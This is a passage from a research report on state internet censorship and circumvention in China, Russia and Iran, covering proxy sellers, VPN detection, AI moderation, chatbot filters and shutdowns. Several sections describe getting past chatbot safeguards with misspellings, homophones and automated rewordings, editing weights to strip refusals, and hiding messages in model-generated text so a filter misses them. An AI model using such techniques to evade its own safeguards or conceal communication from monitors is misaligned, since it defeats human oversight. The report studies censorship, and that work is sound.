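An airport's design makes much of the classification research in earlier sections less relevant. The user connects to an entry server, which passes the traffic to an exit server abroad. Of the entry servers in the 35 airports the researchers subscribed to, 92% were in mainland China, so the user's own connection to them doesn't pass through the GFW. More than half of the available servers used Shadowsocks and another 30% used VMess, both targets of the GFW's 2021 filter. Operators say that leased private lines carry the traffic across the border. The researchers couldn't confirm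 this, but it would explain why airports typically ran at twice the speed of a direct foreign connection.

The same design exposes the sellers to the police. Airports usually take payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which can identify both parties. Operators disguise the income, and one payment page carried the name of a liquor and tobacco shop. The authorities regularly shut airports down, and users cope by buying short subscriptions or keeping a spare. The market survives because free software makes it easy for someone else to open a new airport.

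Sellers are not hard to find, because two software packages run 95% of the sites, and the researchers recognised these packages by the fixed locations of certain files. A subscription then gives the buyer a link to a full list of the airport's entry servers. The median monthly plan costs $4.27, so a censor could subscribe to all 3,431 sites for about $15,000 a month. AI agents could handle the unusual sites and read advertisements written in code words, but ordinary scripts would probably work on most sites because they share the same software. Police time, or how much the state cares, is more likely to limit enforcement.

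The Chinese state may be less concerned about airports (services that sell access to proxies) because many of them censor some sites themselves. Researchers tested 368 sensitive websites through 15 airports that were still working in August 2025. Only two airports let every site through, and 198 of the sites were blocked by at least one. Twelve airports blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and nine blocked news outlets. Some operators seem to do this out of political conviction, and others may hope to attract less attention. Many customers mainly want services such as Netflix and ChatGPT, so they may not notice or care.

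### Russian apps that look for VPNs

In *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, Kolomychenko (2026) argues that Russia has turned to administrative pressure because its filters can't cope with tools such as VLESS. Kolomychenko cites an April 2026 survey in which more than half of Russians aged 18 to 45 admitted to using a VPN.

Russia's Digital Development Ministry gave major internet platforms until 15 April 2026 to restrict access for people with a VPN switched on. Meduza's *22 of Russia’s 30 most popular Android apps* (2026) reports that the digital rights group RKS Global examined 30 popular Android apps before the deadline and found that 22 could detect a VPN, including those of four large banks. Eighteen sent the result to their own servers, and 24 of the 30 sent a list of the apps installed on the phone. By 16 April, all 30 could detect a VPN and 20 blocked or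 restricted people who used one, according to TechRadar's *Major Russian Android apps know who's using a VPN*. Yandex, whose browser and maps are among the 30 apps, told TechRadar that detecting VPNs is common market practice.

An app on a phone has much better information about VPN use than a filter in the network. IzzySoft's *RKNHardering* describes a program that reproduces the Russian regulator's detection method. The program checks whether Android reports an active VPN, looks for installed VPN apps and inspects the phone's network settings. It also connects to one Russian and one foreign website and compares the address the phone appears to have on each. This can expose someone who sends only foreign traffic through a VPN, because the two addresses then differ. Disguising the traffic doesn't help against any of these checks, and none of them needs machine learning.

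These apps withhold a Russian service until the user turns off the VPN, but they don't block the VPN itself. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a designer in Moscow who uses a VPN for WhatsApp, switches it off to buy a train ticket and keeps a second phone. RKS Global also suggests running the VPN on a home router, where a phone app has trouble detecting it. The ministry says in its instructions that detection is harder on iPhones. The checks can also catch people who use a VPN for work.

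The apps could also give the censor proxy addresses. If an app's report travels through the VPN, the company's server sees the address of the proxy. Habib and colleagues say that airports in China may block some domestic websites for this reason. The findings on Russian apps show that companies collect enough data to give the censor proxy addresses, but not that Roskomnadzor has asked for the data.

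AI could matter more for identifying people. According to a summary of RKS Global's *Russian Apps Search for VPNs* (2026), banking apps combine VPN detection with measurements of how hard, where and how quickly someone touches the screen. Such patterns can link several accounts to one person even when a proxy hides their IP address. A bank already knows its customers' names, so the greater risk would be matching its records with those of services where people are anonymous. That would require companies to share data, and RKS Global's findings don't show them doing so.

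Alfa-Bank disabled a client's cards and online banking after a VPN made their logins appear to come from different regions, according to The Moscow Times' *Банки начали блокировать карты за использование VPN* (2026). It was the first known case of its kind in Russia, and a court ruled the restrictions unlawful.

### App stores, payments and hosting

Russia also tries to stop people from getting VPNs. Apple removed several leading VPNs from its Russian store in July 2024 at Roskomnadzor's request, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple bows to Kremlin pressure to remove leading VPNs from Russian AppStore* (2024). In October 2026 Apple removed Incy, which had become an alternative to another popular app, Happ, after Happ disappeared from the store, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026). Incy is a program for connecting to VPN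 servers, so removing it can affect customers of several sellers at once. iPhone users have few other ways to install an app, whereas Android users can download one from a website.

Russia banned VPN advertising in 2025, and in 2026 it ordered mobile operators to disable payments to Apple accounts, which many people used to buy VPNs. Other measures were still proposals in autumn 2026. The ministry wanted to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). A package of anti-fraud measures would push VPN services off Russian servers, as Meduza's *Russia says it’s fighting scammers* explains. That would rule out domestic entry servers like those used by China's "airports" (proxy sellers), though such servers would be less useful in Russia anyway because its TSPU filtering equipment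 can inspect domestic traffic.

Russia doesn't need AI to give orders to Apple or a mobile operator. A language model could help Roskomnadzor find new VPN apps and hidden advertisements faster, and coding agents could help developers replace an app that a store has removed, but Apple could still refuse the replacement.

Removing well-known apps may also push people towards worse ones. RKS Global checked 87 of the most downloaded free VPN apps in Russia and found a Yandex analytics tool in 16, according to TechRadar's *Yandex's analytics tool found in 16 of the most downloaded free VPN*. The tool contacts Russian servers as soon as the app starts, and users can't switch it off. This could help the authorities identify VPN users, although the finding doesn't show that they have used the tool that way.

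Many Russians now keep several VPNs in case one fails, and groups that share access are becoming more common, according to TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web*. A server that a few friends share needs no advertisement, app store listing or public sign-up page, so a censor's fake users are unlikely to get its address.

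## Automated filtering of content on platforms and in chatbots

A VPN lets someone in China read a foreign website, but it can't bring back a post that a Chinese platform has deleted. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin keep users' posts on their own servers, where the companies can read them and remove them for every reader.

Private messages can disappear too. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) recounts how a WeChat user joked to a colleague about "immortality". The message appeared in the user's desktop app but disappeared from their phone, and the colleague never received it. A second user tested the phrase and got the same result.

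A platform can read a post directly, while a traffic filter has to guess from packet sizes. A platform's mistake also usually blocks only one post, while a filter's mistake can cut off a bank's connection. The platform's main expense has been paying people to read. According to China Media Project (2025), many Chinese firms employ thousands or even tens of thousands of people, at their own cost, to meet the state's monitoring demands. Language models can do much of that reading, so they change the cost of censorship more directly here than in traffic filtering.

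### From keyword lists to models that judge meaning

The oldest method is a list of banned words. As Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recount in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), researchers found in 2011 that TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, did most of its filtering in the program on the user's computer. By 2016 WeChat was also blocking combinations of words, which can be more precise. A rule that requires both "Xi" and "150 years" would catch jokes about the parade but not every article about old age. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) counted more than 60,000 censorship rules across eight search services, including those of Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing.

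People can evade a keyword filter by putting the words in an image. A 2018 study of WeChat by Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata found that the company's servers checked images for banned text and compared them with a collection of banned images. The comparison was based on how similar the images looked rather than what they showed, so a mirrored or rotated copy could get through.

Neither kind of list can catch a joke that hasn't been seen before, such as a new one about a past emperor. A classifier trained on labelled posts might, but Law describes what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more people censor themselves or use code words, the fewer examples of dissent a platform has for training. Posts from X or Facebook help only partly, because people there write differently.

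A large language model needs fewer examples because it has already learned the language from a huge body of text, and an operator can give it a new rule by writing a sentence. The data problem probably affects it less, though it may still miss a reference too new to appear in its training data. Law says human reviewers still make the final decision in unclear cases.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has encouraged companies to filter content by meaning. In its report on a 2025 campaign, the CAC credited 360 and another company with improving their "semantic recognition models" to block political and pornographic content more accurately, as quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

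### The dataset found in 2025

A more detailed example came to light in March 2025, after Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari found a set of files on an unsecured server in China. The files take up 300 gigabytes and contain 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Each article comes with the same instruction to a language model. In China Media Project's translation, it tells the model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", assign the article to one of 38 categories, and return the answer in a format other software can read.

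The categories include ordinary subjects such as culture and sports, but three have the highest priority: military matters, social developments and current affairs. "Social developments" includes emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, and "current affairs" includes Taiwan's politics. According to TechCrunch, the instructions also require the model to flag political satire, such as a historical analogy aimed at a current leader. A word list would struggle to catch such an analogy because the text may name only historical figures.

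The articles date from roughly February to December 2024 and range from state media announcements to sensational blog posts. China Media Project examined a small part of the data and found that the labels depended on an article's subject, not its accuracy. The labels were also inconsistent. Stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs.

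The server had links to Baidu, but China Media Project could not confirm whether Baidu produced the data, or whether a company or a regulator chose the categories. It is also unclear what happened to flagged articles. The stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring", and firms in that industry sell analysis of online discussion to local governments and companies, so a flag may have led to an alert for a client instead of a deletion. The files could be a training set or a trial, since 133,000 items is very little for a national platform.

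### The cost of reviewing a million posts

This estimate of the possible saving assumes that a human reviewer takes 15 seconds per post and costs the platform $5 an hour, and that a model processes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per post, including the instructions and its answer. Ablove and colleagues give a price of $2.19 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. Applying that price to every token probably overstates today's cost, because providers usually charge less for input and cheaper models have since appeared.

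Suppose also that 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million posts, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 by mistake. If a person then spends a minute on each flagged post, the costs are:

| Method | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People read every post | 4,167 | $20,833 |
| A model reads every post | 0 | $2,190 |
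| A model reads every post and people check its flags | 182 | $3,098 |

On these assumptions, the model cuts the bill by about 85% even when people check everything it flags. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the total would fall to $1,127, with $219 going to the model and the other four-fifths to human reviewers. Beyond that point, a more accurate model would save a platform more money than a cheaper one.

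Only 8% of the model's flags are correct in this example, which would be a serious problem for a traffic filter that blocked everything it flagged. A platform can send the 10,890 flagged posts to reviewers, or hide them and accept the mistakes.

The comparison assumes that people would otherwise read every post. In practice they probably read mainly posts a keyword filter had already flagged, so with AI a platform might spend as much as before but examine far more posts. Law says it remains unclear whether AI has significantly reduced what China spends on "stability maintenance", its term for public security.

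### Russia's search for banned pages, images and video

Roskomnadzor searches for banned material with a system separate from the machine learning traffic filter that Meduza described. According to The Bell, tender documents imply that the search system can find copies of banned material and classify an author's opinion as positive, negative or neutral. In 2023, Roskomnadzor typically took three hours after publication to identify an illegal item. It wanted AI to help cut the delay to one hour by the end of 2026, and it also aimed to reduce the error rate from 20% to 10%.

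Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *The kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026) names two systems already in use: Oculus, which searches for banned images and video, and Vepr. It credits them with blocking 1.289 million resources in 2025 and 5,500 addresses a day, and puts their effectiveness at about 60%. The agency, which belongs to a country at war with Russia, doesn't explain these figures. Blocking 5,500 addresses a day would total about 2 million a year, so the first two figures must measure different things or one is wrong. "Effectiveness" could mean the share of banned pages that the systems find or the share that stay blocked.

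The 10% error rate is just as vague. It could mean that one block in ten was a mistake, which would be about 129,000 of the 1.289 million blocks. It could also include banned pages that the system missed.

The Ukrainian agency expects the new traffic filter to analyse text, images, video and audio as well. A filter in the network can't read those on an encrypted page, so Roskomnadzor would have to visit the page or get the material from the platform.

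### Filters around chatbots

A chatbot can produce banned text in answer to an innocent question. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed the accompanying registration in 2024.

Companies can comply by training the model to refuse or avoid a subject, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also put a separate filter around the model, which blocks questions or answers regardless of the model's training.

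Ablove and colleagues studied the filters on five Chinese services in March 2025 by decrypting the traffic to and from their own browser. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they chose 80 questions and prepared each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 versions to each service five times. A filter usually left a trace in the traffic, such as an error code, that distinguished it from a refusal the model had been trained to give.

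| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | During or after the answer |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | During the answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | During the answer |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Before any answer |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Before any answer |

The filters sometimes acted only after the blocked material had reached the user's computer. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent the browser an answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a content warning. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes blocked a question only after searching the web for it and sending the browser the links they had found.

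Four of the services blocked the same questions on arrival in all five tests. Blocks on answers were much less consistent, because the model can word its answer differently each time. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer at least once, only 29 recurred in every test.

The study measured only the filters, and a filter has less to block if the company has trained its model to avoid a subject. Doubao's low count therefore doesn't show that it is the most open service.

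A later test separated the two layers by accessing the model in two ways. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its maker's own programming interface (API) but answered all 20 through an intermediary company. Across the Chinese models tested, the main trigger was a Chinese leader's name in the documents supplied with the question. The filters therefore interfered with financial analysis, collateral damage that Chinese AI companies presumably want to avoid.

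The Western chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini also filter more heavily on their websites than through their APIs. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) tested both with sensitive statements. One AI classifier labelled 18% of answers on each website as moderated, compared with 13% through ChatGPT's API and 9% through Gemini's. The size of the gap depends heavily on the classifier. Lantern reports that a different classifier put the rates at 82% on the web and 58% through the APIs. Such a gap reveals a filter or a different setting, but not whether a state ordered it.

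### Refusals trained into the model

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a report that China's regulator, the CAC, requires providers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline. About half of the questions to decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8%. Models also gave false answers. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics,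 which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse overall. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the place names and the word for the government in each request. The Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China but only 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. They also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government.

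That pattern matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. But the models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise anyone. American models refused 23% of requests when the setting was China, compared with zero when it was a foreign democracy. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by external filters as refusals, so their figures can't show how many refusals come from the models' training.

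Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's filters. An April 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen refused to answer four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two versions from February 2026 refused none, but their answers scored 5 out of 5 for following the party line, up from 4.83. The sample is small and an AI judge gave the scores, but counting only refusals would have made the newer models look less censored.

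### How long the counter-moves last

Coded language works until the censor learns the code. Chinese internet users call 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, "May 35th". In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues asked five chatbots in Chinese what the phrase means, and four blocked the question. Language models probably shorten the life of a new code word, because they can often infer its meaning from context, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. An entirely new symbol may last longer. Law argues that the authorities can be slow to react to such symbols, citing the blank sheets of paper that people held up in protest against Covid restrictions. He also advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give the censor examples of coded speech.

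In early 2025, Ablove and colleagues could still get every blocked question past chatbot filters by misspelling English words or replacing Chinese words with others that sound the same. To get the answers through too, they asked the model to abbreviate or misspell sensitive names. These tricks work well against keyword filters. A company could probably stop many of them by having a second model read each question and answer, but that would cost more and slow down replies.

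Rewording a request can also overcome trained refusals. In a separate test of 144 requests, Liu and colleagues used a program that tried up to 64 rewordings of each refused request. The program succeeded with 74.5% of the requests that the Chinese models had refused in English. The researchers call these results preliminary, and few people would try 64 rewordings by hand.

Altered images are probably less likely to get past filters than they used to be. A model that recognises what a picture shows can often recognise a mirrored copy and read text at an angle. WeChat may still use comparisons that need less computing power for most images, in which case some of the tricks from 2018 could still work.

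Running an open-weight model at home avoids the company's filter and keeps the questions off its servers, but it doesn't remove censorship the model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over to smaller models distilled from it, that is, trained on its output. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, warn that a model trained on censored text may also be less likely to express banned views, even if nobody has told it to avoid them.

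Users can choose an edited model instead. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that altered R1's weights to remove political refusals while largely preserving its performance on other tests. Results vary between models. When Frank removed a pattern of internal activity linked to political sensitivity from one Qwen model, the model stopped refusing but gave mostly wrong answers, sometimes substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. The same edit did not cause this problem in three other models, but it raised their share of accurate answers only from 47% to 53%.

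A local model is the hardest of these counter-moves for the censor to undo, because the censor can't change a file that someone has already downloaded. Users in China may still need a VPN to download the file, since China blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2023, according to Ball and Hackemann. They also need a fairly powerful computer, and the model's knowledge goes out of date. A local model can't help anyone publish its output on a censored platform.

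Language models can also be used to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text. A model writes by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next words. Two people who share a model and a secret key can use the bits of an encrypted message to determine those choices. If four words are equally likely, choosing one of them conveys two bits. The recipient runs the same model on the text, works out the sender's choice at each step and recovers the message. If the text carries an average of one hidden bit per word, a 25-character note at eight bits per character needs 200 words of cover text.

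A language model can hide a secret message in its choice of words, so that a platform's filter would find only an ordinary post about, say, cooking. If the word choices closely follow the model's probabilities, even a censor with the same model has little to detect. But the platform could destroy the message without detecting it by slightly rewording posts, because one changed word can garble everything after it. Researchers have mostly studied this method in the laboratory, so it is hard to say how long it would last on a real platform. The sender and recipient also have to exchange a key and software beforehand, which makes the method more useful to a few friends than to someone trying to reach the public.

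## Allowlists and shutdowns

Nearly all the tools described so far need an ordinary internet connection to a server that the censor hasn't blocked. A censor can defeat them with an allowlist, which blocks every destination it hasn't approved, or by cutting the connection altogether. Neither method requires the censor to recognise circumvention. Traffic from obfsgen may hide well from a detector that flags unusual traffic shapes, but an allowlist would still block it because it goes to an unapproved address. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) conclude in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that an allowlist works against nearly every tool that relies on a country's normal connections.

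An allowlist harms everyone who uses an unlisted service. Suppose that approved services receive 60% of ordinary flows (an invented share) and that 1 flow in 10,000 is circumvention. The allowlist then blocks about 4,000 ordinary flows for each proxy flow, compared with about 111 for the crude classifier with a 1% false positive rate.

### Russia's mobile shutdowns

Temporary shutdowns of mobile internet have been widespread in Russia since June 2025, according to Re: Russia. The authorities say the shutdowns defend against Ukrainian drones, but Mediazona's *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) notes that they also affect places far from the front, such as Omsk and Tyumen. Central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026. The FSB, Russia's security service, reportedly gave operators lists of base stations to switch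 off. A month earlier, the lower house of parliament had approved a bill that lets the FSB demand shutdowns without citing a security threat.

During a shutdown in Russia, phones can still reach the services on a government list. The list began in September 2025 with 57 websites, including those of banks, state media, Yandex and the state messenger Max. By 12 November 2026 it had more than 900 services and had almost reached its technical limit, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, attributed the limit to constraints on the operators' side but did not explain them. The ministry chooses popular Russian sites and others that government bodies propose, and the security agencies must approve its choices.

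The list also gives the state leverage over companies. Mediazona reports that banks lost their places on it for failing to install equipment that gives the FSB access to communications. The ministry threatened to remove large platforms that did not restrict VPN users by its April 2026 deadline.

*Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that Amnezia, a VPN provider, recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. The disruptions lasted from a few hours to three days and mostly affected mobile connections. Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject, but a survey also suggests that disruptions were common. In March, 77% of Russians polled by the Levada Centre said they had had trouble with mobile internet in the previous month, although some may just have had poor reception.

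The ministry announced one of the latest shutdowns in advance, warning of restrictions in central Moscow from 27 to 29 October (Antoniuk, 2026, *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*). Voice calls, Wi-Fi and sites on the allowlist were to stay available. On 23 November, people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported problems with both mobile and home internet. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) says the cause was unknown, so this may have been an ordinary fault.

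### Iran's shutdowns

Iran is easier to disconnect than Russia because nearly all its international traffic passes through two gateways, the larger of which belongs to the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. Iran also has a domestic network, which can keep banks and government services running when the gateways close.

The table draws mainly on Aceto and colleagues and on *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* by IODA, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that monitors internet outages.

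| Shutdown | Length | Extent | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 5 to 7 days | Nearly all international access | Withdrawing routes |
| September–October 2022 | About 100 hours over two weeks | Mobile networks, at night | Mobile curfews, plus blocking of apps and protocols |
| June 2025 | 2 days to 2 weeks, depending on the source | International traffic down about 90% | Filtering at the gateway |
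| January 2026 | About 10 days, then a partial return | Traffic near zero, domestic network also down at first | Filtering at the gateway |
| February–May 2026 | 88 days | Traffic below 1% of normal in the first weeks | Filtering at the gateway, with exceptions |

Estimates of how long Iran's June 2025 shutdown lasted differ widely. The African Mirror's *Iran's latest internet blackout extends to phones and Starlink* gives 48½ hours, IODA four days, and Aceto and colleagues about two weeks. The shorter figures probably cover only the period when the shutdown was most complete.

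Iran changed how it shuts down the internet after 2019. Networks announce routes so that other networks can send them traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that the share of Iran's address blocks with an announced route fell from 85% to 55% in November 2019. In 2026 it stayed near 86% while traffic disappeared, because the gateway was discarding packets. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, explains that keeping the routes up benefits the state because the gateway can still let chosen users through, whereas without routes nobody in Iran can receive traffic from abroad.

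Iran did not use that option well at first. The shutdown that began on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, also took down the domestic network and the SIM cards of privileged users, which one group of Iranian experts took as a sign of haste. When access returned in late January, traffic was a quarter of its earlier level. The authorities had approved some foreign services, including Google Search, Gmail, GitHub and ChatGPT. WhatsApp, which had worked before, was blocked. People could apply for wider access at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed IP address and signed a pledge not to misuse it.

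The second shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of American and Israeli airstrikes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka counted the machines in Iran that answered internet-wide scans. The number fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to between 10,000 and 11,000. Many of those still answering belonged to network infrastructure, and some were not in Iran at all. (They date the full cut to 1 March, which makes it 86 days long.)

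Officials and their allies kept unfiltered access through "white SIM cards", and operators began selling a service called Internet Pro to a limited group. In *Iran's Internet Blackout*, Madory (2026) measured the effect of these exceptions using data from Kentik, a network-monitoring company. Over ten days in spring, traffic into Iran was orders of magnitude higher than in the first ten days of the January shutdown, and still growing. The data don't show how many people had this access.

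Scans from the same period misleadingly suggested a gradual reopening. The number of visible machines rose sevenfold between early April and 19 May, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka showed that most of the new "machines" were forged replies from a device at the gateway. When they queried whole blocks of addresses, they got identical 46-byte answers even for addresses that no device can have.

Access returned on 26 May. Test connections from five cities abroad all changed within the same 18 hours or so, which suggests a single central decision. But service was still worse than before. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports slower connections in June and great difficulty reaching Instagram and TikTok even with VPNs. Users were still reporting new disruptions in September.

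### What a shutdown costs

Most accounts describe the losses but don't estimate their cost. A teenager in the Russian city of Bryansk told Mediazona that most shops there had stopped taking cards. In Rostov-on-Don, people could not order taxis, and drivers gathered near open Wi-Fi networks to find work.

Multiplying the number of people affected by their average daily loss and the number of days gives a rough estimate of what a shutdown costs. Iran's communications minister has said that about 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy. If each lost $2 a day, a figure invented for illustration, an 88-day shutdown would cost about $1.8 billion. This method can overstate the loss, because some customers buy later and some firms can use the domestic network, or understate it, because it leaves out harm such as being unable to call for help. Russia's losses are harder to estimate, since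 each shutdown covers a different area and shops on the allowlist can still sell online.

Users also pay for ways around the restrictions. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) cites an Iranian vice president's figure of 12 trillion tomans ($54.5 million) for VPN revenue. A user on X put annual sales almost nine times higher but gave no source. Much of this money is a transfer to sellers, so adding all of it to lost output would overstate the economic damage. One user recalled switching a VPN on for a minute at a time during the blackout to make five gigabytes last.

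### What still gets through

An allowlist leaves the approved services as a possible route for blocked material. While Gmail and GitHub were available in Iran, someone abroad could in principle have emailed blocked articles to readers or stored them in a GitHub project. A program could also hide web traffic inside messages on an approved service, though this would be slow and the company might close the account. Russia's list offers fewer such routes because the approved companies are mostly Russian and have to obey the state. In August 2026 the Digital Development Ministry began to pursue listed sites that carried banned material, including VPN advertisements, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

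Circumvention tools can also disguise a proxy as an approved site. Re: Russia cites a VPN developer who says that tools such as VLESS Reality put a permitted Yandex domain in the SNI field. This works if the filter checks only the domain name. If it also checks the IP address, the proxy has to run at an approved address, for example on an allowlisted company's cloud, where the company can find it and shut it down.

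Iran's partial restoration was looser than a strict allowlist. Madory reports that Psiphon reached more than four million daily users during that period. Aceto and colleagues say that OONI's tests still showed Psiphon as blocked. Both may be right, because the app can keep trying different servers and protocols after a short test fails.

People with approved connections can share them, but the state knows who the approved users are. Madory saw the little traffic still reaching Iran drop on 15 March, reportedly as the government cracked down on those users.

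Satellite links avoid the gateways. Since 2022, civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals for SpaceX's Starlink service into Iran, roughly one for every 1,800 people. The terminals are illegal and expensive, and their dishes are visible. In January 2026 jamming destroyed up to 80% of packets in some areas but had little or no effect in others. Newer satellites can connect to ordinary phones without a dish, but Aceto and colleagues found no reports of anyone using them in Iran that month. Starlink users also depend on SpaceX's willingness to provide the service.

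On 30 September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut electricity instead of the internet in a crisis. Digital Impact Lab reads this mainly as an attempt to discourage buyers. A power cut would also stop hospitals and banks, and a terminal with a battery might keep working.

Messages can also travel without an internet connection. Bitchat and Noghteha, an Iranian app based on it, pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth until they reach the recipient. People downloaded Noghteha more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January. Delivery can be slow and needs enough phones close together along the way. A message can't leave the country unless someone in the chain has an outside connection. Reviewers found serious security flaws in Bitchat in 2025, and Noghteha's code is secret, so both are risky for protesters. In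 Russia's Vologda region, one man told Newsweek that he had resorted to changing the name of his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother.

### Better filters and the choice to shut down

Better classifiers could make shutdowns less necessary, because a censor that can accurately block a messenger or a VPN has less reason to disconnect everyone. Iran's approach in 2022 fits this view. According to IODA, the state left fixed lines on to limit economic and political damage, while blocking apps and protocols to control what people could reach.

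The events of 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret. In June 2025 Iran used deep packet inspection, throttling and a list of permitted protocols, all at a central gateway, according to *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025). Aceto and colleagues say that millions of people kept some access to the global internet. In January 2026 the state cut almost all access. Detecting VPNs more accurately might have made that shutdown unnecessary, but Iran also cut landlines and its own domestic network, so it seems to have wanted to stop people from contacting each other at all. Better VPN detection would not achieve that. If Russia's shutdowns are meant to stop drones, better detection would not replace them either.

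The other possibility is that better sorting makes shutdowns easier to tolerate, and therefore longer. Madory argues that each exception relieves some of the pressure on Iran's government to restore access. The near-total shutdown in January began to ease after ten days, while the second, which had a growing system of exceptions, lasted 88 days. This fits his argument, but the second shutdown took place during a war, which could by itself explain its length. In Russia, Vedomosti's *Как прошли три дня ограничений мобильного интернета* (2026) reported after the October restrictions that subscribers and businesses were adapting. A list that keeps banks and shops online probably helps them adapt.

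So far, this sorting has needed little or no machine learning. A white SIM card is an entry in an operator's records, and Russia's list names services officials have approved. Classifiers could matter more for traffic that is hard to list in advance, such as company VPNs used for remote work. Russia's ministry proposed a separate list for company VPNs in its instructions on detecting VPNs. It also told companies to check whether people used them during working hours, and to compare location data in unclear cases. A trained model could combine such clues and let more business traffic through during a shutdown.

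Russia may be a better test, because it is developing both approaches at once. *Access Denied* (2026), a report by the opposition Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), describes allowlist trials spreading from war-affected regions to Moscow while Roskomnadzor was planning its machine learning filter. The filter existed by November 2026, but the October shutdowns are weak evidence of its effect, since no outside observer has established when it began to influence blocking. If the filter replaces shutdowns, they should become rarer in regions where the threat from drones hasn't changed. If it makes them more tolerable, they should last longer while more approved traffic gets through.

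## Who gains from automation: the arguments and the effect on users

Governments eventually lift most shutdowns. The rest of the time, users' access depends on how quickly censors and the developers of circumvention tools respond to each other. AI could speed up both sides. A censor might recognise a new way of disguising traffic in days instead of months, and developers might replace it in days too. Who gains depends on what each improvement costs and how many users put up with the interruptions.

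### A simple model of the contest

The "offence-defence balance", a term from military theory, here means how much one side must spend to cancel the effect of each extra dollar the other side spends. If a censor spends $10 million on faster detection and developers can undo the effect with $1 million of faster repairs, each of the censor's dollars costs ten cents to cancel. That favours the tools unless the censor has more than ten times as much to spend.

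A simple model shows what the spending buys. Let *D* be the number of days a disguise works before the censor detects and blocks it, *R* the number of days developers then need to ship a replacement, and *L* the share of users who lose access in between. Over many rounds, the average share of access that users lose is

loss = *L* × *R* ÷ (*D* + *R*)

The table uses invented numbers, with 80% of users losing access during each outage.

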